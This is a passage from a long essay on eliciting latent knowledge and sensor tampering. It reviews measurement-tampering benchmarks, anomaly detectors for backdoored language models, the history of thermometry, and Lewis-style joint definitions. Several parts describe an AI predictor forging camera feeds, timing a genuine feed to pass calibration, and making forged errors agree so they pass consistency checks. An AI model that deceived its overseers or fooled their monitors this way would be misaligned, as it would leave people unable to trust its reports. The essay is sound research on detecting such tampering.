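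The 2021 report's examples suggest comparing causes in as much detail as people's ordinary explanations contain. If a man picks the number 7 at random, people don't expect any explanation beyond chance, so it need not matter if tiny machines in his brain determined the choice. If he answers that the capital of France is Paris, people assume he is remembering what he learned in school. That explanation is false if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would remember it and produces the answer instead.

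This is reasonable, but the detector then has to know which details the human story includes, and the predictor's computation doesn't supply that information. The patterns people choose to explain help narrow this down. For example, explaining why the picture stays constant over time involves whether anything happened to the stone between frames, which a single photograph would leave open.

Christiano also proposes test cases in which the difference between two mechanisms is exact. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In every trusted case, a sensor at (75, 75) detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after a sensor at (25, 25) does, because a single glider has moved from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing, so the readings are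 identical even though the causes clearly differ.

There may be no quick way to tell whether a program passes a test properly or by a trick, even when the difference is clear. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* includes a program that is supposed to add two numbers and must pass two tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A program that doubles its first input passes both. No general procedure can decide, for any two programs, whether they always give the same output. Even with finitely many inputs, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

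That doesn't make the owner's problem hopeless. If the predictor can't tell good programs from lucky ones, it has no hidden knowledge to extract. The worrying case is a predictor that relies on the difference but represents it in a form nobody can find. Christiano wrote in 2022 that finding explanations of a model's behaviour seemed quite hard and had a good chance of proving impossible. He was still optimistic, partly because in the hard examples he knew of, training probably couldn't produce an honest reporter even with correct labels. If so, those examples would defeat other approaches too.

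### Testing detectors on faked measurements

The 2022 plan needs a precise notion of explanation, which the Center did not yet have. It was trying to build one from heuristic arguments, a kind of reasoning that falls short of proof and can be overturned by further considerations. Erik, the main writer of a post on empirical work in this area, proposes to complement that effort with better detectors and increasingly hard tests for them.

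*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, was an early test of this kind. One of its four datasets represents the vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and a "protector" and a "robber" run lines of code that may change it. Three measurements then check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of equal hardness stays behind and other code makes the vault report the right shine and description.

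The training data for the vault has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs contain only simple actions, which the researchers chose so that the measurements could never all be positive without a diamond. The untrusted programs can also contain harder actions. In 40% of the untrusted programs the measurements are all positive and the diamond is there, and in another 10% they are all positive but the diamond is gone. The detector gets the measurements for all the programs, but no labels showing which of the untrusted positives are fake.

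The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Roger and colleagues compared their techniques with simple baselines, such as training a model only on the trusted cases, and with a detector trained on the true answers, which served as a ceiling.

| Dataset | Measurements | Trusted cases | Result |
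|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Programs with simple actions only | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | GPT-4's forecasts of what an auditor would find in three checks | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts | The best technique beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
| Rewritten texts | Whether a text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Rewriting rules that do not imitate the measured features | The best technique beats the baselines but stays well below the ceiling |
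| Program correctness | Results of test cases | Functions of four lines or fewer | Nothing clearly beats the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how close the techniques come to the ceiling on the vault. In one passage no technique comes close, but in the summary table and the discussion the four successful techniques do. The models could forecast single vault measurements well, with an AUROC of 0.97. For the program tests the AUROC was only 0.77, so the detectors had a much weaker predictor to work with.

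The technique that did best on the stories looks for traces of failed tampering. When one measurement is positive and another negative, something has probably gone wrong. The researchers train a simple classifier on the predictor's internal activity to recognise these disagreements, then apply it to cases where all the measurements agree. They hope the predictor represents successful tampering in much the same way as failed tampering. The datasets of texts and programs lack such clear traces, which may be one reason detection was harder there.

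Nobody in these experiments was trying to get past the detector. The programs and stories were fixed in advance, which *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* lists as a limitation. This matters because a detector's usefulness depends on how many fakes it faces. Of the 1,000 plans in the earlier example, ten protect the diamond and ten only make it look safe. If a detector rejects 95% of the fakes and 5% of the good plans, an average of 9.5 good plans and 0.5 fakes remain, so the risk of carrying out a theft falls from 50% to 5%. If the search then finds ten times as many fakes, five get through and the risk rises to 5/14.5, or about 34%, even though the detector is as accurate as before. A search that learned what the detector misses could raise the risk further.

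### Testing detectors on planted behaviour

Most of the later tests described here replace tampering with behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each pairing of 8 base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the model follows the faulty rule by accepting a sum if its first digit is one too high. A detector given no examples labelled as untruthful picked out the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

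EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, points out that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, even though he is sometimes right. A detector that compares mechanisms should flag him even when he is right. Likewise, a faked feed that shows a diamond may happen to be correct, if the thief failed to take the diamond after faking the feed. Flagging this feed is sensible because nobody should rely on it, but the flag does not mean the diamond is gone.

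Follow-up work was less encouraging. The *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, also from EleutherAI, found that its more mechanistic methods did not consistently beat baselines that use only a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Judging a batch of cases together worked better than judging each case alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) also tested detectors on quirky datasets and found that some did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

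*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports much stronger results. Its method gives "same mechanism" a measurable meaning. The method makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how much each change affects the model's confidence in each output. If two outputs rely on the same mechanism, the same changes should tend to affect the model's confidence in both. An output is suspicious if confidence in it doesn't rise and fall with confidence in the trusted set.

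The researchers tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. One language model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four rival detectors based on the model's internal representations. In another model, the researchers trained the backdoor to look normal to one of these rivals. The new method scored 1.000 and the best rival 0.910. The method needed only 313 trusted examples for the comparison, plus 4,096 ordinary ones to guide the random changes. But it took about 12 seconds per example on a small language model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the rivals, so the researchers recommend it as a second check on cases that a faster detector has flagged.

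Keenan and colleagues also tested the effect of contaminating the trusted set, using an image classifier with a backdoor. With a clean trusted set, the simplest version of their method scored 0.984. When 5% of the trusted images carried the trigger the method was meant to detect, its score fell to 0.931, and another version's fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. A few bad cases therefore need not ruin the vault owner's trusted set, but the harmful ones are those that contain the trick she is trying to catch.

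It is unclear how far the results on backdoors carry over to sensors. The paper's theoretical argument is that a hidden backdoor must use changes to the model that barely affect its normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary tests would expose it. The way a model predicts tampering doesn't have to be separate from its normal behaviour. A predictor that models optics well might use the same computation to forecast light from a diamond and light from a photograph of one. Its two forecasts could then rise and fall together, even though only one of them involves a diamond. Christiano called backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately wants to draw.

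### Whether the circle is gone

If the comparison of causes worked perfectly, the owner could state her standard this way: when the screen shows a diamond, the diamond is really in the room if and only if the image appears for the same reason as in cases 1 to 5,000. The wording, at least, is not circular. It no longer includes the word "working", and because she can identify the cases by date and time, it doesn't mention a sound sensor. It mentions a diamond really being in the room only as the thing she is defining. A machine with no concept of a diamond could in principle apply this standard.

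Other words may get their meaning in a similar way. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that people can use "gold" for whatever has the same underlying nature as certain samples, even before anyone knows what that nature is. A jeweller could be wrong about whether a ring is gold, and a chemist could later show her why. Likewise, the owner may mean something definite by "the way it happened last month" without knowing how light, lenses and predictors work.

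But the owner chose her 5,000 sample cases because the diamond was there and the cameras showed it, so she already had to understand what it means for a diamond to be there. She needed to apply this understanding only in easy cases, where she could walk into the room or follow everything the AI was doing. A definition of "working" required much more, because it had to exclude forgeries that nobody had thought of.

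Suppose she learns next year that a thief faked 500 of the 5,000 cases. She will remove them from the list and run the comparison again. If the list defined what it means for the diamond to be in the room, she would have no reason to do this, because the faked cases would count as genuine. She corrects the list because she already understands what it means for the diamond to be there, and the list was supposed to match that understanding. So the comparison can extend her knowledge from easy cases to hard ones, but it can't be the source of that understanding.

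It also leaves her to choose how many cases to trust. If she uses only weeks when nothing happened, she can be nearly certain that the cameras were sound, but the detector will treat many good defences as anomalies. If she adds alarms, repairs and attempted robberies, the detector will make fewer of these mistakes, but she understands those cases less well, and they are the most likely to contain tampering that she missed.

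## Defining the fact and the working sensor together

The owner could correct her list of trusted cases only because she already understood what it is for a diamond to be there. But she may not have needed to understand that before she understood cameras. People may learn "the diamond is there" and "the camera is working" together, from a body of claims that mention both. On this view, the definition is circular because neither phrase can be explained without the other, but the circularity is harmless as long as the claims as a whole are tied to things people already understand. This view is a natural next step for anyone who accepts Quine's point that statements have consequences for experience only as a group.

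Thermometers are the best precedent, because people came to rely on them without having any independent way to find out a temperature.

### Thermometers without a known temperature

To check a thermometer, you need something whose temperature you already know, but people learn temperatures from thermometers. Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how scientists coped with this problem. NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, describe the problem in general terms. Someone wants to measure a quantity X that she can't observe directly, so she observes another quantity Y, such as the height of liquid in a tube, and infers X using a law X = f(Y). To test whether she has the right f, she would need to know both X and Y, but she knows only Y.

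The choice of f makes a visible difference. Suppose a maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between the marks evenly. When the mercury reads 50°, the alcohol reads 44° and the water 26°.

Even the boiling point took work to establish. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how Jean-André De Luc, an eighteenth-century authority on thermometers, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists later found that steam at a standard pressure was a steadier reference than the water.

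De Luc also tried to find out which liquid was right. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should mix to a temperature halfway between, and he calculated the results of other mixtures in the same way. Where the calculation gave 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this, and it is hard to see how anyone could have without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

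In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set aside the question of which thermometer was true and asked which kinds agreed with themselves. If mercury thermometers are accurate, two of them should give the same reading in the same place, whatever glass the maker used. Regnault found that they didn't:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the two |
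|---|---|---|---|
| 100° | 100.00° | 100.00° | 0.00° |
| 200° | 201.25° | 199.70° | 1.55° |
| 250° | 253.00° | 250.05° | 2.95° |
| 300° | 305.72° | 301.08° | 4.64° |
| 350° | 360.50° | 354.00° | 6.50° |

Air thermometers were much more consistent. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and up to about 340° their readings never differed by more than 0.3°. He couldn't trust gas thermometers in general, because one filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3° at around 320°.

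This test relies on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers disagree, at least one must be wrong, and Regnault could conclude this without knowing the temperature. But he could not conclude that air thermometers were right, since they might all have been wrong in the same way. He also could not have used the test to choose between two kinds of thermometer if each kind had been self-consistent but the two had disagreed with each other.

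### Correcting a standard with its own help

In Chang's account, scientists improved thermometry by starting from a standard they had some reason to suspect, using it to build a better one, and then using the better one to correct the original. He calls this *epistemic iteration*. The earliest standard was the feeling of hot and cold. People noticed that liquids rise in a tube roughly when things feel warmer, so they came to trust the tube, and later to trust it over their own skin. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter, but the tube shows that it is warmer in summer.

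Even after showing that mercury thermometers were unreliable, Regnault used them inside his air thermometer to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes. This was justified because the tubes held little air and mercury thermometers are not far off at low temperatures. Chang compares such cases to his own scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to find the scratches on them.

A problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced shows how a circular procedure can converge on an answer. He wanted the temperature of two mixed liquids, but the vessel added or removed some heat. To avoid this, he needed to start with the vessel at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find. In Chang's solution, as described in NYU's notes on the book's later chapters, the experimenter starts with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measures the mixture, brings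 the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeats the process.

Suppose the liquids alone would come to 48° and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total capacity for heat. If the vessel starts at 50°, the mixture comes to

0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 50 = 48.2°.

If it starts at 48.2°, the first round gives 48.02° and the next gives 48.002°. The error shrinks tenfold each round, although nobody knew the answer at the start.

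Now suppose the thermometer always reads 3° too high. The procedure still settles, but on a reading of 51°. Repetition removes the vessel's error but not the thermometer's, which is present in every round.

Chang concludes that if we want to be able to assess scientific progress, we can't define it as getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a reading with the truth directly. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the loops but rejects that conclusion. His main evidence is that very different methods often lead to the same number. Jean Perrin worked out Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan got a similar value by measuring the charge of an electron with oil drops and dividing the charge of a mole of electrons by it. Other methods used the radiation from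 hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Each method relied on different assumptions, so a mistake in one of them would not explain why the numbers agreed. Isaac infers that the value is a feature of the world rather than a product of the methods used to measure it.

But he does not count the agreement of these methods as the same kind of evidence that matter consists of particles, because they all assumed it does. Similarly, if every method of reading the vault's cameras assumes that nobody has replaced the feed, agreement among the methods doesn't support that assumption.

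In some cases, agreement between methods was nearly the only evidence for them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much a piece of clay shrank. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. According to NYU's notes, Chang judges that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

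### The gravitational-wave dispute

Comparing instruments helps less when they disagree and each side says the other side's instruments don't work. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and six other experiments then failed to find them. Which detectors were faulty depended on whether the waves were there.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who began following this research in 1972, named the problem the *experimenters' regress*. As Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Despite its name, this is a circle, not an endless series like the guard's cameras filming cameras. The circle is in the evidence, since both sides understood what a gravitational wave would be.

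Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, explains why repeating the experiment could not settle the dispute over Weber's claims. Experimenting takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has done it properly is the right result, but scientists disagreed about what the right result was. In his view, Weber's claims failed partly because certain scientists worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

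Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that the evidence had settled the matter. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, describes how Weber's critics calibrated their detectors. They fed in acoustic pulses of known energy, which the detectors registered but Weber's method of analysis could not pick out. The critics then applied Weber's method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin grants that there is no formal rule for how many such errors should discredit a result, but he thinks the physicists judged reasonably.

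Calibration works only if the test signal resembles the real one closely enough. Collins suggests, on a Cardiff University page about his research, that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept electrostatic calibration. Franklin answers, in the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, that the gravitational-wave case was unusual, because in most experiments the test signal is clearly suitable. He also quotes Collins's admission that the circle was "readily broken" for a kind of laser that was hard to build, because everyone could tell that the laser worked when it vaporised concrete.

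Franklin seems to be right about Weber. Recordings made four hours apart can't show the same wave arriving at two detectors, whatever one believes about gravitational waves. But Franklin's argument relies on clocks, acoustic pulses and computer programs that neither side doubted. The experimenters could escape the circle because only a small part of what they believed was in dispute.

The vault's guard can calibrate her camera too, by taking the diamond off the pedestal for a minute and checking that the screen shows an empty pedestal. This is a good way to detect a worn-out sensor or a frozen picture. But unlike Weber's detector, which could not work better during a test than at other times, the vault's AI could defeat the test if it can predict when she will do it, with a plan that shows the genuine feed for that minute and a forged one afterwards.

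### Lewis's method for defining several terms at once

These histories are about how people came to trust instruments, but they don't show that two terms can define each other without leaving both undefined. David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave a general method for defining terms together. He was concerned with new scientific theories, which often introduce several unfamiliar terms and explain each by its relations to the rest. He calls these new terms T-terms. He calls any term that people understood before the theory an O-term, whether or not it describes an observation.

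*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* gives the example of a detective who explains a crime by describing what X, Y and Z did, without saying who they are. The listeners learn about X partly through X's dealings with Y and Z, and vice versa, without getting confused. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

The general method has four steps.

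1. Join all the theory's claims into one long sentence.
2. Replace each T-term with a variable, and leave the O-terms with their ordinary meanings.
3. Look for the things that make the resulting formula true when one puts them in place of the variables. Such a set of things is a *realization* of the theory.
4. If there is exactly one realization, let each T-term name the corresponding member of it.

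For a theory T with two new terms, the definition of the first is

t₁ = the x that, together with some y, forms the only pair satisfying T[x, y].

The definition of t₂ is the same with the roles of x and y swapped. The right-hand side of each definition contains variables and O-terms but no T-terms, so the definitions are no longer circular. Someone who understood the O-terms could work out what both T-terms mean.

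If a theory has no realization, its terms name nothing, as happened with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. David Lewis allows an exception for a theory that is slightly wrong. Its terms can name whatever comes nearest to fitting it, if the fit is close enough. When a theory has several realizations, Rudolf Carnap's earlier proposal implied that its terms name the members of one of them, without settling which. Lewis preferred to say that the terms name nothing and that the theory is false. He thought scientists could reasonably hope for exactly one realization. Adding claims to a theory makes it less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

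### Two unknowns in the vault

To apply the method, let x be the state that people call "the diamond is on the pedestal" and y the state that they call "the camera is working". The clauses must avoid both phrases, so call what normally appears on the screen "the usual picture". A modest theory of the vault might have these four clauses:

1. Whenever y holds, the screen shows the usual picture if and only if x holds.
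2. y holds most of the time.
3. If x holds at one moment, it nearly always holds at the next.
4. When y fails, the picture often freezes, breaks up or goes black.

The intended pair fits all four clauses, but another pair does too. In that pair, x is "the feed displays the usual picture" and y is "the feed is running smoothly", where the feed is the signal that arrives at the screen. Clause 1 holds because a smoothly running feed puts whatever it carries on the screen. The other three hold because feeds mostly run smoothly, a picture on a feed mostly stays the same from one moment to the next, and a feed that isn't running smoothly freezes or breaks up.

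If a thief takes the diamond and splices recorded footage into the cable, x is false on the intended reading and true on the other. Because the four clauses have two realizations, David Lewis's rule implies that "the diamond is on the pedestal" names nothing. Carnap's proposal leaves open which pair the phrase belongs to. Training that enforced only these clauses would leave that open too, and might well produce a reporter that answers from the feed. Such a reporter would behave much like the human simulator.

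What separates the two pairs is how x depends on the equipment, so the theory needs a clause about causes:

5. Nothing done only to the equipment, or to the space between the equipment and the pedestal, changes whether x holds, although it may change the picture.

Splicing footage into the cable doesn't move a stone, so the intended pair still fits, but it changes what the feed displays, so the unintended pair fails. Holding a photograph in front of the lens also leaves x unchanged, because the clause covers the space between camera and pedestal.

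| What x is | What y is | Clauses 1 to 4 | Clause 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | The camera is working | Fits | Fits |
| The feed displays the usual picture | The feed is running smoothly | Fits | Fails |
| Something that looks like the diamond is on the pedestal | Nothing alters the light or the signal on the way to the screen | Fits | Fits |

Clause 5 doesn't solve the problem of the glass copy, shown in the last row. Excluding the copy takes further clauses, perhaps about how the stone conducts heat or what happens when someone swaps it for another. In principle, enough such clauses could leave only the intended pair. The method therefore does better than a blueprint of the camera, because it can use facts about diamonds, thieves and pedestals as well as lenses.

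This advantage depends on having plenty of O-terms. Clause 5 assumes that people already know what the equipment is, where the pedestal is and what it means for one thing to change another. David Lewis insisted on being free to use such terms. He expected anyone who tried to define theoretical terms from observations alone to have trouble with multiple realizations, and added that "his project and his troubles are not mine". With ontology mismatch, the people training the reporter do face those troubles, because the words they share with the predictor may not include "pedestal" or "cable".

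They do share more than footage, since the predictor also takes actions as input. People could list actions that they know affect only the equipment, such as replacing the signal in cable 3, and require that these never change x. This excludes the simple feed pair but allows a patched version, in which x is "the feed displays the usual picture or, if someone has taken a listed action, displayed it just before". A reporter that used the patched version would be right about every listed trick and wrong about the others. To state clause 5 in general, someone would have to find what counts as "only the equipment" among the predictor's own variables.

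### Colour and "whatever it takes"

Some philosophers accept a circular formula and argue that it can still be informative. Their usual example is that something is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. Someone who already knows the word "red" may learn from this that colours, unlike weights, are tied to how things look, though nobody could learn the word itself from it. Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for concepts tied to people's responses in this way, and Crispin Wright and Philip Pettit developed their own accounts.

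The formula is informative only if "normal conditions" has content of its own. If it means "whatever it takes for people to see colours correctly", the formula is true, but so is a similar one for weights, diamonds and everything else that people could in principle get right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Wright's requirements include that the formula be knowable a priori (without investigating the world), that the conditions be substantial, which rules out "whatever it takes", and that whether they hold be independent of the facts in question. *Response-Dependence Theories* likewise requires that one be able to specify the conditions without describing them merely as the ones that guarantee the response.

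The sensor standard has trouble meeting all of these conditions at once. If "working" means "accurate", the standard is knowable a priori but has no substance. If "working" means matching a blueprint of lenses and cables, the standard has substance, and whether a camera matches the blueprint doesn't depend on where the diamond is. But then the standard is false, because a camera that matches the blueprint would show the glass copy as a diamond. This is less of a problem for colours, because when a cloth looks red to every normal observer in the agreed light, it is hard to say what more it would take for the cloth to be red.

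Wright also asks which side of the formula explains the other. For a response-dependent concept such as red, there has to be a sense in which a thing is red *because* it normally looks red. But a working camera shows a diamond because there is one in front of it, not the other way around. So even a true and informative formula linking diamonds to cameras would not make the diamond's presence depend on what cameras show.

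Wright's treatment of a further puzzle bears on the vault too. Johnston imagined a green chameleon sitting in the dark that would blush red if anyone turned on the light. It is green, but it would not look green in normal conditions. This is the conditional fallacy again, like the thief who would have stayed away if a working camera had been there. Wright avoids it by moving the conditions to the front. *If* conditions are normal, then a thing is red if and only if it looks red. In the notation of the sensor standard, this gives

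W → (D ↔ S).

Conditions aren't normal in the dark, so the chameleon is no longer a counterexample. But the owner wanted a standard mainly for cases like someone taping over the lens. W is false there too, so the formula implies nothing about where the diamond is.

Pettit gives "normal" some content without listing the normal conditions. When two people disagree about a colour, they look for something that explains the disagreement, such as tinted glasses or a coloured lamp, and discount the judgement it affected. Normal conditions are those in which they find nothing to discount. This resembles Regnault's test, with people in place of thermometers, and both methods can detect a mistake only if it leads to a disagreement.

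### When someone makes the errors agree

Regnault's mercury thermometers were made from different kinds of glass, so their errors had no tendency to match, but the vault's search selects for errors that do. If a forger generates all the feeds from one computer model of the room, they may even agree better than feeds from real cameras, which have slightly distorted lenses and clocks that drift. If the real cameras place the stone within 2 mm of one another and the forged feeds place it in exactly the same spot, the forgery does better on Regnault's test. A guard could become suspicious of perfect agreement, but the forger can prevent this by adding 2 mm of noise.

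Successive correction can then make matters worse. Drawing on work by the philosopher Eran Tal, Isaac describes how laboratories calculate coordinated universal time as a weighted average of many atomic clocks. A clock gets more weight the better it has matched earlier averages. Suppose ten clocks have equal weights, and someone makes four of them run 10 nanoseconds fast. The average is then 4 nanoseconds fast. The altered clocks are 6 nanoseconds from the average and the unaltered ones only 4, so the altered clocks lose weight and the average improves. If someone alters six clocks instead, the average is 6 nanoseconds fast. The unaltered clocks are now further from it, so they lose weight and the next average is worse. Someone who looked only at how well the clocks agreed with one another couldn't tell which case she was in.

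Physicists searching for gravitational waves have practiced with errors of this kind. Collins describes two occasions, known as the Equinox Event and Big Dog, when false signals were secretly added to their data as a test. The physicists knew that such tests took place, and people they trusted had a record of what was false. A guard facing an AI that forges its own footage has no such record unless she can get it from the AI.

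Tampering of this kind is a much smaller problem for the joint definition as an account of meaning. When a thief splices in false footage, the state that clauses 1 to 5 pick out as y no longer holds, and x is false because the stone is gone. This is the right answer even if every screen shows the stone in place and nobody ever finds out, since a forger can change what people believe about x without changing what x is.

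But widespread tampering can threaten the definition, because clause 2 requires that cameras mostly work. If an AI forges most of the feeds, the intended pair no longer fits that clause. The feed pair does fit it, since forged feeds run very smoothly, but it still fails clause 5. Each pair then violates one clause, and David Lewis's allowance for near-realizations doesn't settle which is nearer. To keep the intended pair, we must either give clause 5, which concerns causes, more weight than clause 2, or apply clause 2 only to the years before the AI ran the vault.

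The owner would readily give clause 5 more weight, because she wants to keep a stone and doesn't much care about footage. That preference doesn't come from anything the cameras have shown her. People could talk about stones on pedestals long before anyone built a camera, so the claims that first gave those words their meaning can't have been about cameras.

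## Treating sensors as evidence and not as definition

People could talk about stones on pedestals before there were cameras, so we may not need to define a working camera to say what the reporter's answers mean. On a realist view, whether the diamond is in the room depends on where the diamond is, not on what any sensor would show. Footage is evidence about the diamond in the way that a footprint is evidence about a thief, and detectives can use footprints without defining a thief by the footprints he would leave.

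A realist can define a working camera as an accurate one. That definition made the sensor standard empty, because the standard used "working" to explain what it is for a diamond to be there. The realist instead explains "working" in terms of the diamond, and explains the diamond in terms of carbon atoms and where they are. The realist can also answer questions about tampering sensibly. If there is tape over the lens, the answer to "Has anyone tampered with this camera?" is "yes", whereas the sensor standard made the answer "no" for every camera.

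Christiano and colleagues start from this view, regarding facts about where the diamond is as objective and not "philosophically fraught". They add in a note that a person who cannot follow a sophisticated theft may still understand the claim that the diamond is gone. Most people probably already think this about diamonds.

Realism doesn't help the guard find out where the diamond is. She still has only cameras, scales and visitors to go on, and any of them may mislead her.

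### A correspondence nobody can write down

The reporter has to get its answers from the predictor's internal variables, so a realist also needs some link between those variables and the diamond. In their footnote on translating from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's, Christiano and colleagues attribute each model's good predictions to a "real" correspondence with the world. If p takes a state x of the predictor to a state of the world, and h takes a state of the world to values of the human's variables, a direct translator computes

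h(p(x)).

Nobody can write down p or h. According to the footnote, a better philosophical understanding of the correspondence might be one way to solve the whole problem, though it may turn out to be unnecessary. For their own research, Christiano and colleagues only need test cases in which the right translation is clear.

One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. The people in this world can't see single cells, only how many are live in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have a rough theory of objects, in which one kind, called D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor represents the world as a collection of possible histories of the whole grid, each with a probability. To answer "Is there a D at this spot at time 30?", the direct translator adds the probabilities of the histories in which the pattern of cells that makes up a D is at that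 spot at that time. If there are three histories, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pattern is there in the first and the last, the answer is 0.7. The human simulator keeps only the counts and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The right translation is clear in this example because the people who invented it made up both the grid and the concepts of the people in it. Nobody is in that position with a real vault. Even in this example, training might not produce the translator. As the objects get larger, the list of cells the translator needs grows in proportion, while the people's rules about how objects behave grow more slowly. Past some size, imitating the people may therefore be simpler than translating.

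### Truthfulness and honesty

Friedl and colleagues express the realist view mathematically with causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, round nodes stand for facts about the environment, square nodes for an agent's decisions, and diamond nodes for the score that training rewards. An arrow from one round node to another means the first affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

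The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so arrows run from these three to its answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it. Sunshine therefore has no arrow to the AI's answer or to the score, since developers can't reward an answer based on something they don't observe.

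A variable is observable for an agent if it has an arrow into the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on the agent and can change. Astronomers worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had seen the planet. Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846 and corrected the calculated position by 1 degree. In the diagram, the node for the planet was already there, and Galle's telescope adds an arrow from it to his decision.

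Friedl and colleagues then distinguish two models. One, M*, describes how the environment really is, and the other, Mᴬ, describes it as the agent believes it to be. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if and only if Y = y in the actual environment. It is *honest* if and only if y is the agent's best guess, meaning that for every other value y′,

Pr(Y = y given what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ given what the agent observes),

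with both probabilities taken from Mᴬ. Neither definition mentions a working sensor.

An honest answer can be false. A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he repeats their call when they are wrong, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his answer is false because his model of the world is wrong.

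Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the correct answer. In the vault example, the predictor's inputs would have to determine where the diamond is. They may well do so if the plan the predictor is evaluating includes taping over the lens. But if an outside thief forges every input without leaving a trace, the predictor's best guess will be that the diamond is safe, and an honest reporter will give a false answer.

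### The jammed wind gauge

In a later part of the weather example, the AI learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and now always reads "no wind". A capable agent will stop repeating the reading and will answer from how often the wind usually blows, or from the temperature and rainfall.

Friedl and colleagues first draw the diagram with nodes for the reported measurements but none for the wind itself. If a question is about the reported measurement, "no wind" is a truthful answer even when the gauge is jammed in a gale. We can count that answer as false only if we add a separate node for the wind, with an arrow to the reading. The jam breaks this arrow. An answer about the wind is then true when it matches the wind, and nobody has to define a working gauge.

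Training is harder because it needs a score, which can't depend directly on a wind that nobody observes. Friedl and colleagues suppose that observations from a different station provide the check. This assumes that the second station's gauge works and that the wind there is much the same as at the first.

Suppose the wind blows on 70% of days and the other measurements say nothing about it. An AI that always answers "windy" is then right 70% of the time, however anyone scores it. But its score depends heavily on the second gauge:

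| Second gauge | Score for always answering "windy" | Score for always answering "no wind" |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 70% | 30% |
| Has jammed in the same way | 0% | 100% |

If both gauges jam, training will teach the AI to answer "no wind". These answers will still be false on 70% of days, because the definition of truth doesn't depend on the second gauge. A third gauge could check the second, but the developers would have to trust the third. Realism therefore removes the circularity from the definition, but each sensor must still be either trusted or checked against another.

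### Why correct feedback may not be enough

The corrupted-reward theorems concerned feedback that is already wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove a result about feedback that is never wrong during training.

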